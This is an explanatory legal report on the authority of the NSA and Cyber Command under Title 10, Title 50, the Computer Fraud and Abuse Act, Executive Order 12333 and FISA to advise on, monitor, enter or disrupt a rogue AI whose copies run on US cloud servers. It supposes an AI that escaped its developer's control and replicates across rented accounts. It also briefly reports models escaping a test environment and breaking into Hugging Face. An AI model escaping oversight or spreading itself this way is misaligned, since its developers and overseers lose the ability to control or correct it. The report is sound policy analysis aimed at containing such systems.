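# Legal limits on the NSA and Cyber Command acting against AI on US infrastructure

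## What are the NSA and Cyber Command, and why might they be needed against a rogue AI?

The National Security Agency (NSA) and United States Cyber Command are the two parts of the US Defense Department that specialize in breaking into computers. The NSA is an intelligence agency that collects foreign communications and data and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Cyber Command is a military command that defends the armed forces' networks and attacks those of adversaries. Their legal powers developed around foreign targets. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator and is no longer reliably under their control, could instead run on rented servers in Virginia or Oregon. No known statute or court decision directly addresses that case, so what the two organizations could lawfully do must be inferred from rules that Congress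 and successive presidents wrote for other purposes.

### Two organizations under one officer

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on cyberspace operations lists the NSA's two primary missions as signals intelligence (intercepting communications and other electronic signals) and protecting "national security systems", the networks that carry classified and military information. General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, called it a "foreign intelligence organization" in his statement to a House subcommittee, *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). The NSA is part of the intelligence community, but it is also formally a combat support agency, and it sits in the Defense Department because fighting units are among its main customers.

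Cyber Command is much younger than the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the command says that Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation in June 2009. The new command absorbed two military task forces, one that defended networks and one that attacked them. The NSA lent it people and equipment to get started, and the two still share a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. Since 2018 it has been a unified combatant command, the same rank as the commands that run US operations in Europe and the Pacific. Its main operating force reached full strength that year, with 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that Rudd told lawmakers the command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and that he expected more in 2026.

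One of Cyber Command's assigned missions is to defend US critical infrastructure, but its domestic role is limited. The Department of Homeland Security leads on protecting infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service notes that military cyber forces may deploy after a major attack on it "only when directed to do so". Cyber Command can prepare for this mission, but it needs separate authority to enter a particular American computer.

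As of September 2026, the same officer led both organizations, an arrangement officials call the "dual hat". The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd to both posts by 71 votes to 29 (SecurityWeek, *Senate Confirms Joshua Rudd to Lead NSA and US Cyber Command*), nearly a year after the firing of General Timothy Haugh in April 2025. Rudd took over in March 2026. In September, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) described a rapid restructuring of the agency. Even people familiar with the restructuring were unsure how it would change the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command.

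The case for the dual hat is mostly about speed. DefenseScoop's *Trump's cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he'll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026) reported that Rudd promised at a January hearing to be objective about whether to keep it. In April, after taking office, he told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that it let him make decisions "at the speed of war". A 2022 study sponsored by the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence also favored keeping it, but the public account of its conclusion comes from Haugh, who held both jobs. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress might want an independent account.

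Having one officer lead both organizations would help against a rogue AI, because the person who learns where its copies are running would also command the people able to stop them. But the arrangement does not combine the organizations' legal powers. Rudd has one set of powers as director of the NSA and another as commander of Cyber Command, and he may lack the authority in one role to give an order that he could lawfully give in the other.

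### Title 10 and Title 50

The United States Code sorts federal statutes by subject into numbered titles, including Title 10, "Armed Forces", and Title 50, "War and National Defense". Officials use these numbers as shorthand for two kinds of legal authority. Cyber Command acts under Title 10 authority, which covers military operations. The NSA does most of its collection under Title 50 authority, which covers intelligence activities and covert action. Each has its own approvals and congressional overseers, broadly the armed services committees for Title 10 and the intelligence committees for Title 50.

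An operation carried out by military personnel need not be labeled a military operation. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) opens with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Navy SEALs carried it out, yet Leon Panetta, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, called it a "title 50" operation and said that he had held overall command. On Panetta's account, the label depended on whose authority the SEALs were acting under.

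The same computer operation can fall under different legal rules depending on who orders it and why. For example, an operator at Fort Meade might break into a server abroad and erase it. If the order came down the military chain of command as a properly approved clandestine operation, the law treats the erasure as a traditional military activity, which does not require a presidential finding. If an intelligence agency gave the order and intended to hide the American role, the erasure is covert action. It then requires notice to the intelligence committees and a presidential finding, without which it is unlawful.

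Lawyers have been uneasy about this since Cyber Command was created. Wall (2012) quotes the policy analyst James Lewis asking of its commander, "Does he get to pick and choose between them?" Watford (2024), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, argues that cyber operations erase the distinction between military and intelligence activity, and blames much of the friction on "bureaucratic territoriality". Some of the friction is more practical. The reporter Mark Pomerleau explains in ThreatBeat's *Splitting Commands, Balancing Missions* that Cyber Command often works through infrastructure built for Title 50 spying, so an attack can expose the sources and methods on which intelligence collection depends.

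Most of this argument assumes a foreign target. It concerns which arm of the government may act against a computer in, say, Iran, and who in Congress must hear about it. If the computer is in Virginia, choosing the right title doesn't settle much, because the government must first establish whether either title covers action inside the United States.

### Why anyone would think of them

The NSA and Cyber Command might be needed against a rogue AI because of their skills and their access to the most capable AI models. Abroad, they routinely find hostile software on unfamiliar networks, get in without the owner's help and take the software apart. Few civilian agencies can do this at the same scale.

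Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labeled a "supply chain risk". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that the agency tried the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and only then explored using it for attacks.

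The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only customizing the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations*, and the targets they had in mind were the networks of countries such as China and Iran. The reports are therefore decent evidence that the NSA has unusual tools and people who know how to use them, but no evidence that it is allowed to use them against an American data center.

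Later that month, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test, an authorized mock attack (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). An agency with such a model is well equipped to defend networks, but a rogue AI of similar ability would be a formidable intruder, and a cloud provider's ordinary security staff might struggle to stop it.

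Cyber Command started later, but its request for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. A task force spanning both organizations is working out how to run commercial models on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites reporting by Politico.

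The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps American companies defend their networks, had no access to Mythos in late April, when the NSA did, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That may have changed since, but it illustrates the general problem that the strongest tools belong to agencies that focus abroad, while agencies with weaker tools are mainly responsible for computers at home.

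A cloud provider owns its machines and can switch off a rented account in seconds, so it may not need the NSA's help against a rogue AI. Military or intelligence help starts to matter if the provider cannot tell which accounts the AI is using, or if new copies appear faster than staff can close old ones. It would matter most if the AI had got into the provider's own control systems. This is still partly speculation, but less so since July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn of a "sustained loss of control" over AI agents built for hacking. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the paper, has also analyzed how such agents could acquire the computing power and money to keep running. The research organization RAND reports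 in *Infinite Potential* that it put policymakers through a simulated attack of this general kind, and many participants thought that current capabilities would not be enough.

### The standard case

The legal answers depend heavily on the facts, so this report uses a standard case, in which copies of a model built by a US company are running on accounts rented from a US cloud provider, on servers inside the United States. The developer did not put them there and cannot recall them. Nobody has evidence that a foreign government or group is behind them.

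Each of those facts matters legally. The developer and the provider are both American companies, which makes them "US persons" under surveillance law, a category that also covers citizens and permanent residents. The servers probably also hold other customers' data, perhaps on the same physical machine. The accounts could belong to a shell company that the AI set up or to a real customer whose password it stole. An operator who broke into a real customer's account would be looking through an innocent person's files.

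The lack of a known foreign sponsor matters most, because military and intelligence powers most often depend on there being one. Rudd told the Senate that foreign hackers frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. An attack from a US server could therefore be domestic or foreign in origin. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the first hours of a real incident, the government might have to choose a legal basis for acting before it knew which of these was responsible.

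### Advising, monitoring, entering, disrupting

"Acting against" a rogue AI can mean at least four things, and the law treats them differently. Rudd's April statement includes a real example close to each. Every example involves a foreign target, the network owner's consent, or a civilian agency carrying out the disruption.

Advising means giving information to the people who control the machines. The NSA might tell the provider what the copies' network traffic looks like, and the provider would then search its own records and close the accounts. Both organizations routinely share information this way. Cyber Command trades information with more than a hundred companies through a voluntary program called UNDERADVISEMENT, and in October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the FBI in a public advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government. Advice raises the fewest legal problems because no government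 operator accesses the computer. Sharing in the other direction is more delicate, because a provider that hands over its customers' data is helping the government to watch them.

Monitoring means observing what the AI sends, receives or does without changing any of it, such as by copying the traffic between two rented accounts. Surveillance law governs monitoring, and its rules depend heavily on who is communicating and from where. Rudd's example was Section 702, the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US providers without individual court orders. He told the senators there was no substitute for it. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, and the standard case involves no known foreigner abroad to target anyway.

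Entering means getting inside a machine, with a borrowed password or by exploiting a flaw, and looking around. The nearest military practice is the "hunt forward" mission, in which a Cyber Command team searches a partner country's networks for intruders. Cyber Command ran more than two dozen of these missions in 2025, each with the partner's consent. A US cloud provider could presumably give similar permission, but it is much less certain that this would cover the contents of an account it has rented to someone else.

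Disrupting a rogue AI means stopping it by killing its processes, deleting its copies or cutting its connections. The military calls this a cyber effects operation, which disrupts, degrades, manipulates or destroys computers or data, whereas an intelligence operation only collects information. Cyber Command has contributed such effects to military operations abroad, including the 2026 operations in Venezuela and against Iran. On ransomware and cryptocurrency theft, Rudd says only that his command and the NSA "enable" efforts by the FBI, the Treasury and others to disrupt the criminals.

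Once an operator has access to a computer, disrupting it takes little extra technical work. One command lists the running programs, and another stops one of them. The second command can destroy evidence or take down an unrelated business that shares the server. If a soldier types it on American soil, it may also count as law enforcement, which Congress has largely forbidden the armed forces to do since the nineteenth century.

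## What do Title 10 and Title 50 allow, and do those powers reach computers inside the United States?

No provision of Title 10 or Title 50 clearly authorizes Cyber Command or the NSA to disable software on a private server inside the United States, and the main cyber statutes don't expressly forbid it. Some of the wording in Title 10 is broad enough to cover domestic servers, but every time Congress has authorized Cyber Command to act against a particular enemy, that enemy has been foreign. The wording is settled law, but applying it to a rogue AI requires inference.

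### Cyber Command's charter

Congress provided for Cyber Command in section 167b of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*. The command's principal mission is to direct and coordinate military cyber operations "to defend and advance national interests in collaboration with domestic and international partners". That phrase does not limit the command to foreign networks, and the mention of domestic partners suggests that Congress expected it to do some work at home. Until January 2021, the section described a narrower main function, which was to prepare cyber forces for whatever missions they received.

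Cyber Command's mission does not by itself give it the power to enter a particular computer, though. Most of section 167b concerns organization, including which forces belong to the command, who trains them and who controls their budget. The section gives the commander authority over "all affairs of such Command relating to cyber operations activities", but that authority is internal to the military and doesn't determine which computers the military may enter. Under subsection (e), the section does not authorize any activity that would require notice to the intelligence committees if the Defense Department carried it out as an intelligence activity. General Rudd therefore could not cite the section as authority for spying or covert action.

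### The general power to conduct cyber operations

Section 394 of Title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, has the broadest wording. It directs the defense secretary to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them "to defend the United States and its allies", including in response to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power against the United States or a US person.

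Before 2018, the section covered only operations in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. Congress rewrote the sentence that year, and the word "including" now makes a foreign attack one example of what the military might defend against. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the military may defend the United States against an AI shutting down American hospitals, whoever is behind it. The same section's definition of a clandestine operation supports this argument a little, because it covers defense against "attacks or malicious cyber activities against the United States" without specifying the attacker.

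This is a reasonable reading of one sentence, but under subsection (e), nothing in the section may be read "to authorize specific military activities or operations". Section 394 confirms that cyber operations are a normal part of what the armed forces do, but an operator who wants to erase something still needs authorization from another source. The section does not define "appropriately authorized" or mention servers on US soil.

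The surrounding provisions also suggest that Congress had foreign enemies in mind. The 2018 defense authorization act, which rewrote section 394, set a national policy of responding to the "malicious cyber activities of foreign powers". For attacks on domestic infrastructure, it ordered a pilot program to improve how the Defense Department answers requests for help from civilian authorities. A 2019 law requires an annual report to Congress on cyber effects operations, with each summary organized "by adversarial country". These provisions don't forbid a domestic operation, but it would be odd for Congress to have granted such an unusual power in 2018 and then organized the reporting by foreign country.

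Congress has once authorized military cyber operations against criminals not backed by a government. A December 2023 provision lets the defense secretary conduct "detection, monitoring, and other operations in cyberspace" against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons over the southern border. Unlike some other cyber provisions, it does not confine the operations to foreign networks, but the military must act in support of other federal departments and in coordination with them. Congress may have thought section 394 was not enough by itself, or it may only have wanted to remove doubt. Either way, the provision shows that Congress can write an authorization for operations against a non-state threat, and it has not written one for AI systems.

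### Notice to Congress

Section 395 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The current U.S. Code defines this as an operation by the armed forces intended to achieve an effect "against a foreign terrorist organization or a country" that the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry some risk, such as damaging bystanders' systems or provoking retaliation, unless the secretary decides that it deserves notice anyway.

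A rogue AI without a sponsor is neither a country nor a terrorist organization, so this 48-hour rule would not apply. Congress rewrote the definition in January 2021 to depend on the enemy rather than the location. Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, described the earlier version as covering operations meant to have an effect in a foreign location outside existing hostilities. An operation against an AI on a server in Virginia would not have met that definition either.

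The Pentagon would probably still have to tell Congress about such an operation. Section 394 requires a quarterly briefing about "any military activities or operations in cyberspace", with no exception for domestic ones. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber tool as a weapon, if one of its departments has approved the tool for that use under international law. This applies wherever the target is. If Cyber Command stopped a rogue AI with an approved tool, the Pentagon would probably have to notify the defense committees within 48 hours.

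These rules have gaps even abroad. In *The Bloody Nose*, Ali (2019) argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Section 395 also expressly provides no new authority, so prompt notice would not make an operation lawful.

### Four countries and "foreign cyberspace"

Section 1642 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 (printed in the U.S. Code in the notes to section 394) comes closest to advance permission for Cyber Command to strike. It applies when the president and defense secretary, or their deputies, determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. Cyber Command may then receive authority to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat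 and deter the attacks.

The standard case meets neither condition, because no listed country is responsible and the servers are in the United States. In 2022 Congress enacted a similar provision, section 1511, without the list of countries. It applies if the president determines that any "foreign power" is conducting a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure. But it still only authorizes operations "in foreign cyberspace". Congress presumably kept that limit on purpose, since it removed the other one.

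Neither provision defines "foreign cyberspace", and the phrase is hard to apply. The Defense Department treats cyberspace as one global domain. According to *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022), the department divides it into three layers that can be in different countries: the physical equipment, the logical network that runs over it, and the online identities that people use. Suppose a Russian intelligence officer controls a hijacked server in Ohio, so that the identity is foreign but the equipment is American. The more natural reading is that section 1642 covers the officer's machines in Russia and not the victim's machine in Ohio, though a lawyer might try to argue that the server is also in foreign cyberspace.

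That ambiguity does not help the government in the standard case, which involves no foreign equipment and no known foreign identity. If some of the copies moved to the same provider's data center in Ireland, the equipment there would be in foreign cyberspace, but sections 1642 and 1511 would still require a foreign state or other foreign power to be behind the attacks.

### Can the president act without a statute?

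In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (July 2020), Chesney argues that section 1642 does not confine Cyber Command to the operations it authorizes. He calls the section a "belt-and-suspenders" provision, meaning that Congress removed any doubt about operations against the four countries without conceding that the president needed its permission. The text supports him, since section 1642 disclaims any effect on the defense secretary's existing authority to conduct cyber operations.

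Chesney also considers the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, has held that a military operation may need Congress's consent only if it amounts to "war". That depends largely on whether American service members face serious danger for a sustained period. The office concluded that neither the 2011 air campaign in Libya nor the 2018 strikes on Syria met the test. A cyber operator at Fort Meade is in much less danger than a pilot over Libya, so on this view hardly any cyber operation would need a vote in Congress. Chesney says an operation might be an exception if it did something like cut off a large population's electricity for a long time. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits unauthorized "hostilities" to about sixty days, adds little further restriction because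 the executive branch interprets "hostilities" in much the same way as "war".

He also notes that a test based on danger to American troops makes less sense as the military learns to do serious harm from a distance. If the test considered the risk of escalation instead, some cyber operations might need authorization.

The Office of Legal Counsel's test divides the decision to fight between Congress and the president. It does not settle what soldiers may do to an American company's server in Virginia. That depends on the Bill of Rights and on criminal statutes that apply inside the United States. Chesney finds no "obvious examples" of general domestic laws that would significantly constrain Cyber Command, but he is discussing operations against targets such as Russian election interference and Iranian forces, so it would be a mistake to apply his conclusion to operations inside the United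 States.

Congress had also given Cyber Command some authority through the 2001 and 2002 general authorizations for the use of military force. Chesney writes that a military task force relied on them for cyber operations against the Islamic State. Neither would cover an AI with no connection to a terrorist group or a foreign enemy. That would leave the president's constitutional power to repel attacks, but nobody has established that this power covers software without a foreign sponsor.

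### Covert action and traditional military activities

The covert action statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, covers hidden government operations only if they are meant to have an effect overseas. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must issue a finding stating that the operation is important to national security and necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives". The finding must be in writing unless the situation requires immediate action.

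The foreign focus comes from a 1974 law in which Congress barred the Central Intelligence Agency from spending money on overseas operations other than intelligence collection unless the president approved them. Chesney explains that Congress wanted to stop presidents from plausibly claiming that they had not known about such operations. Congress later extended the definition to every part of the government but kept the requirement of an overseas effect.

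Deleting an AI from a server in Virginia is therefore not ordinarily covert action. A possible exception is an AI attacking banks in Germany from that server, because stopping it would have an effect abroad and might serve a foreign policy objective. Even then, a presidential finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute, so the domestic obstacles would remain. The NSA would face an additional obstacle because Executive Order 12333 generally reserves covert action for the CIA unless the president decides that another agency would do better.

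The statute excludes "traditional military activities", and for years it was unclear whether secret cyber operations qualified. Some officials asked whether hacking resembled anything armies had historically done. Others relied on a compromise between Congress and the first Bush administration, under which an operation qualified if military personnel commanded and carried it out and hostilities were either under way or the subject of approved planning. Congress tried to settle the matter in 2011, but its wording was vague and the dispute continued. By 2018 the lawmakers negotiating the defense bill were complaining that the executive branch had "squandered years" on it. Section 394(c) now treats any clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity if the president or the defense secretary has authorized it, even when the government intends to deny its American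 origin.

The term "traditional military activity" in section 394(c) applies only "for the purposes of" the covert action statute. Someone thinking about a rogue AI could easily mistake it for a general approval. An operation against a Virginia server probably wouldn't need a finding under that statute, so calling it a traditional military activity wouldn't help the government.

### Who approves an operation

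Presidents have mostly kept their rules for approving cyber operations secret. The Obama administration's classified 2012 directive required several agencies to approve significant operations, according to former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service. The White House acknowledged in September 2018 that it had replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is also classified. NSPM-13 reportedly gave Cyber Command's commander more authority. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes it as letting the Defense Department start operations without prior White House approval, and reports that the Biden administration began reviewing it. The public record does not establish which rules apply today.

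Under a 2019 provision, also numbered 1642, the defense secretary must notify the armed services committees within 15 days of being delegated any cyber authority that the president would otherwise hold, or of approving a plan for using it. The notice must include "a list of countries in which such authorities may be exercised". That wording does not exclude the United States, but it is hard to believe that Congress expected to see it listed.

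A delegation changes who may approve an operation and how quickly, but it cannot authorize anything the president could not lawfully order. NSPM-13 might save Rudd a week of meetings before an attack on a server in Iran. Its text is secret, but it could give him no more power over a server in Oregon than the president already has.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets an interagency committee direct the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect a national security system from a threat. (The numbering restarted, so this NSPM-12 is not the predecessor of the 2018 memorandum.) If a rogue AI reached one of these systems, the government would be defending its own property under a clear chain of command. The committee's power would not extend to other customers of a commercial cloud, even if that cloud also serves the Pentagon.

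The White House's August memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), covers private companies that conduct cyber effects operations for the government against foreign criminal groups. The Justice Department and Homeland Security run the program, and the Pentagon helps prevent agencies from interfering with one another. A company must stop if it discovers that it has unintentionally targeted a US person or "an information system residing in the United States". The memorandum does not prohibit every operation that affects Americans, but the Justice Department must first check whether such an operation needs authorization from a court or someone else. The memorandum does not bind Cyber Command's own operations, but a military operation on the same server would presumably require at least as much care as this civilian law enforcement program does.

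### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. One of its offenses covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer (U.S. Code, 2008). Almost any machine connected to the internet qualifies. A command that shuts down another customer's program on a cloud server looks very much like this offense, unless someone entitled to authorize it has done so.

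Subsection 1030(f) of the act exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of "an intelligence agency of the United States". The exemption does not mention the armed forces. *Cyberspace* (Picard, 2015), a student comment in a George Mason University law journal, quotes it in full.

Picard concludes that service members acting under purely military authority are probably violating the act, and that people whose computers they damage could sue them personally. Service members assigned to the NSA and working under its authority are exempt, so two service members on the same campus could have different legal protection. Her main precedent is *Nardone v. United States*, a 1937 case about alcohol smugglers. A statute provided that "no person" could intercept and divulge a message without the sender's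 permission, and the Supreme Court held that this included federal agents. Picard argues that the same reasoning applies more strongly to the act, because Congress listed the agencies it exempted and left the military out.

There is a good argument against applying the act to operations abroad. The act also covers foreign computers that affect American commerce, so on Picard's reading much of what Cyber Command does overseas would be a crime. Congress affirmed those operations in 2018, three years after she wrote, and can hardly have meant them to be crimes. Courts also sometimes avoid applying a general law to officials where the result would be absurd, and *Nardone* itself gave the example of not applying a speed limit to a police officer chasing a criminal. As Picard acknowledges, soldiers do not commit murder by killing enemy combatants in a lawful war. Chesney's survey of the law on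 military cyber operations does not mention the act.

Each of these answers depends on the operation being lawful to begin with. That is easy to accept when the server is in Tehran, but it is the point in dispute when the server is in Virginia, and section 394 does not supply the missing authorization. Picard's argument is therefore probably stronger for domestic operations than for foreign ones, although no court has ruled on it in either setting. The August 2026 memorandum offers some indirect support. It requires compliance with section 1030 and describes the program as part of "investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement", which closely follows the wording of the exemption. Its drafters evidently thought that government hacking should fit within the exemption.

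Rudd could not solve the problem by giving the order as director of the NSA. The exemption covers "protective" activity by an intelligence agency, which could arguably include killing a dangerous program, but only if that activity is "lawfully authorized". The NSA's protective mission concerns national security systems, not commercial clouds, and the exemption removes liability under one statute without giving an agency any new power.

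### Applying the rules to the standard case

Suppose Cyber Command has found forty copies of the AI on rented servers in Virginia, and the provider has not asked for help. An operator could delete them within minutes. The operator's lawyer would find that section 394 is broad enough to describe the mission but does not authorize this operation. Sections 1642 and 1511 would not apply, a covert action finding would not fit, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might make the deletion a crime. A cautious lawyer would advise against the deletion without a specific order from the president on constitutional grounds, and might still advise against it with one.

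If there were evidence of a Chinese sponsor, the president could authorize Cyber Command to attack the sponsor's systems in China, and the argument that the military was defending the country would be much stronger. But the forty copies would still be outside "foreign cyberspace", so the government would lack clear statutory authority to act against the AI itself, even though it could lawfully disrupt the people controlling it.

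The provider's consent would probably matter more. If the provider let the operator into its systems, the access would no longer be "without authorization", which would remove most of the difficulty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though perhaps not for an account that the AI had stolen from a real customer. Consent alone would not give soldiers a mission inside the United States, so military help is more usually based on a request from a civilian agency.

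The NSA has even less power than Cyber Command to disrupt the copies, because its usual Title 50 work is collecting intelligence. It might at least be able to watch them and tell the provider what it saw, if surveillance law allows that.

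## May the NSA monitor an AI system running on a US server?

The NSA ordinarily may not monitor a rogue AI on a US server without evidence of a foreign connection. The agency's mission is to gather intelligence about foreigners, and FISA lets a court approve surveillance only of foreign powers and their agents. The server's owner can remove some of these obstacles by consenting to the monitoring, but that consent helps the FBI more than the NSA. Most of these rules are settled law, but applying them to software that works for nobody requires inference.

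### A mission limited to foreign intelligence

President Ronald Reagan issued *Executive Order 12333* (1981) to assign duties to each intelligence agency, and President George W. Bush revised it substantially in 2008. The NSA's main duty under the order is to collect signals intelligence "for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes". The agency does most of its collection under this order alone. FISA "only regulates a subset" of the agency's signals intelligence, according to a 2013 NSA fact sheet quoted by The Intercept (2014).

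The order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists. The definition depends on whom the information concerns, not on how serious the danger is. The standard case involves no known foreigner, so information about the copies might not be foreign intelligence, even if it is extremely valuable to the government.

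Counterintelligence doesn't cover the standard case, in which the AI is not acting on anyone's behalf. It does include protecting the country against sabotage, and an AI that wrecks a hospital's computers is doing something similar. But the order covers only sabotage "for or on behalf of foreign powers, organizations, or persons", their agents, or international terrorists. A lawyer could try to read "persons" as including Americans, but that reading is strained and would still require the AI to be acting for someone.

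Even if a foreign sponsor were proven, the NSA's role would be fairly narrow. The order directs the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services' intelligence branches to "conduct counterintelligence activities", and its definition of counterintelligence includes disrupting an adversary's operations. It does not list conducting counterintelligence among the NSA's duties. The NSA collects signals intelligence that others use for counterintelligence, so evidence of a Chinese sponsor would let it watch the copies but would not obviously let it stop them.

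The NSA could still come across the AI by accident. Suppose its analysts are watching a criminal group's server in Moldova and see the AI buying stolen passwords there. The order allows agencies to keep "incidentally obtained information" that may point to a crime, and the NSA could pass the lead to the FBI. The first warning of a rogue AI might well come this way. But the analysts could not then start collecting from the AI's accounts in Virginia.

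### Collection inside the United States

Part 2 of the order restricts what the agencies may do inside the United States. Under section 2.3, they may collect information about US persons only under procedures the attorney general has approved. When foreign intelligence has to be collected inside the country, the FBI normally collects it. The NSA may do so only if the intelligence is "significant", and never to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

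Section 2.4 requires intelligence agencies to use the least intrusive technique feasible. It also bars all of them except the FBI from searching property in the United States without consent, apart from narrow exceptions that do not apply to the NSA. Section 2.5 lets the attorney general approve, for intelligence purposes, a technique for which the police would need a warrant, but only after finding probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

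The Defense Department applies these rules through a 2016 manual, which the NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces with notes on how it applies to the agency. Under the manual, the NSA may conduct electronic surveillance of a person in the United States "only for foreign intelligence or CI [counterintelligence] purposes." Analysts must also presume that any person or organization in the United States is a US person until specific information shows otherwise. An analyst who knows only that an unidentified customer in the United States has rented forty machines in Virginia must start by treating that customer as a US person. Even an internet address can count as information about a US person.

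Breaking into a machine is harder to justify than watching its traffic. Under the manual, intruding on someone's property to obtain "stored electronic data or communications" is a physical search if the police would need a warrant to do it. The NSA's copy marks the whole procedure for physical searches as not pertaining to the agency. An NSA operator who entered a rented account to copy the AI's files would therefore appear to be using a technique not allowed under the agency's own rules, unless the entry was a necessary part of lawful electronic surveillance. The NSA can ask the FBI to carry out the search, but only for a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence purpose.

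The NSA's strongest basis under the manual is the provision on threats to safety. The agency may deliberately collect information about US persons to protect someone if its director, or a delegate, decides that a person's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. The provision does not require a foreign connection, and an AI tampering with hospital equipment would probably qualify. But the information must be necessary for an authorized intelligence mission, and the provision does not authorize a wiretap because it covers what the NSA may collect rather than how.

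The director can also approve an exception to the manual when a threat is too urgent for the usual review by the Pentagon and the Justice Department. The manual still requires all activities "in all circumstances" to comply with the Constitution and the law. General Rudd could therefore waive a Pentagon procedure in an emergency, but not a statute. He also could not avoid the manual by acting as head of Cyber Command, because the manual binds the combatant commands when they conduct intelligence activities.

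The president could rewrite Executive Order 12333 to give the NSA a domestic mission against AI systems. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so few people could use the old text to challenge the change. FISA would be a much bigger obstacle, because only Congress can change it.

### What FISA counts as surveillance

Congress passed FISA in 1978 to regulate intelligence surveillance inside the United States. An official who conducts "electronic surveillance" without authority from a statute commits a crime. Two parts of the definition of "electronic surveillance" in the U.S. Code's *§ 1801. Definitions* could apply to a data center.

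One part of FISA's definition of electronic surveillance covers acquiring the contents of a wire communication "to or from a person in the United States" if the acquisition happens in the country and no party has consented. Tapping the cable between a Virginia data center and the rest of the internet would usually qualify. FISA defines "contents" to include the identity of the parties and the existence of a message, so recording which accounts contact each other could be surveillance even if nobody reads what they send.

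Traffic between two machines inside the same data center is a harder case because it may not count as a wire communication. A wire communication has to travel over facilities run by a common carrier, a company that carries messages for the public, such as a telephone company. A cloud provider's internal network may not belong to a common carrier.

The definition also covers using a device in the United States to acquire information in some other way, if someone reasonably expects privacy and the police would need a warrant. This would plausibly include a program that an NSA operator planted on a rented machine to record its commands and memory. Together, the two parts of the definition cover most of the useful ways to watch an AI in a data center, if a person with a privacy interest is involved.

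### Could an AI be an "entity"?

FISA defines a person as any individual, or "any group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". Software is not an individual or a corporation, but it could be an entity in the ordinary sense of the word. However, courts usually interpret a general word in a list by looking at the words around it, and everything else on this list is a human being or an organization of human beings. Congress had no reason to consider anything else when it passed FISA in 1978. A court would probably hold that an AI is not a person under FISA, though the word "entity" leaves some room to argue otherwise.

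If a court accepted that an AI was an entity, the AI would be a person under FISA but not a US person, because even a model built in California fits none of the categories of US person. FISA gives non-US persons less protection.

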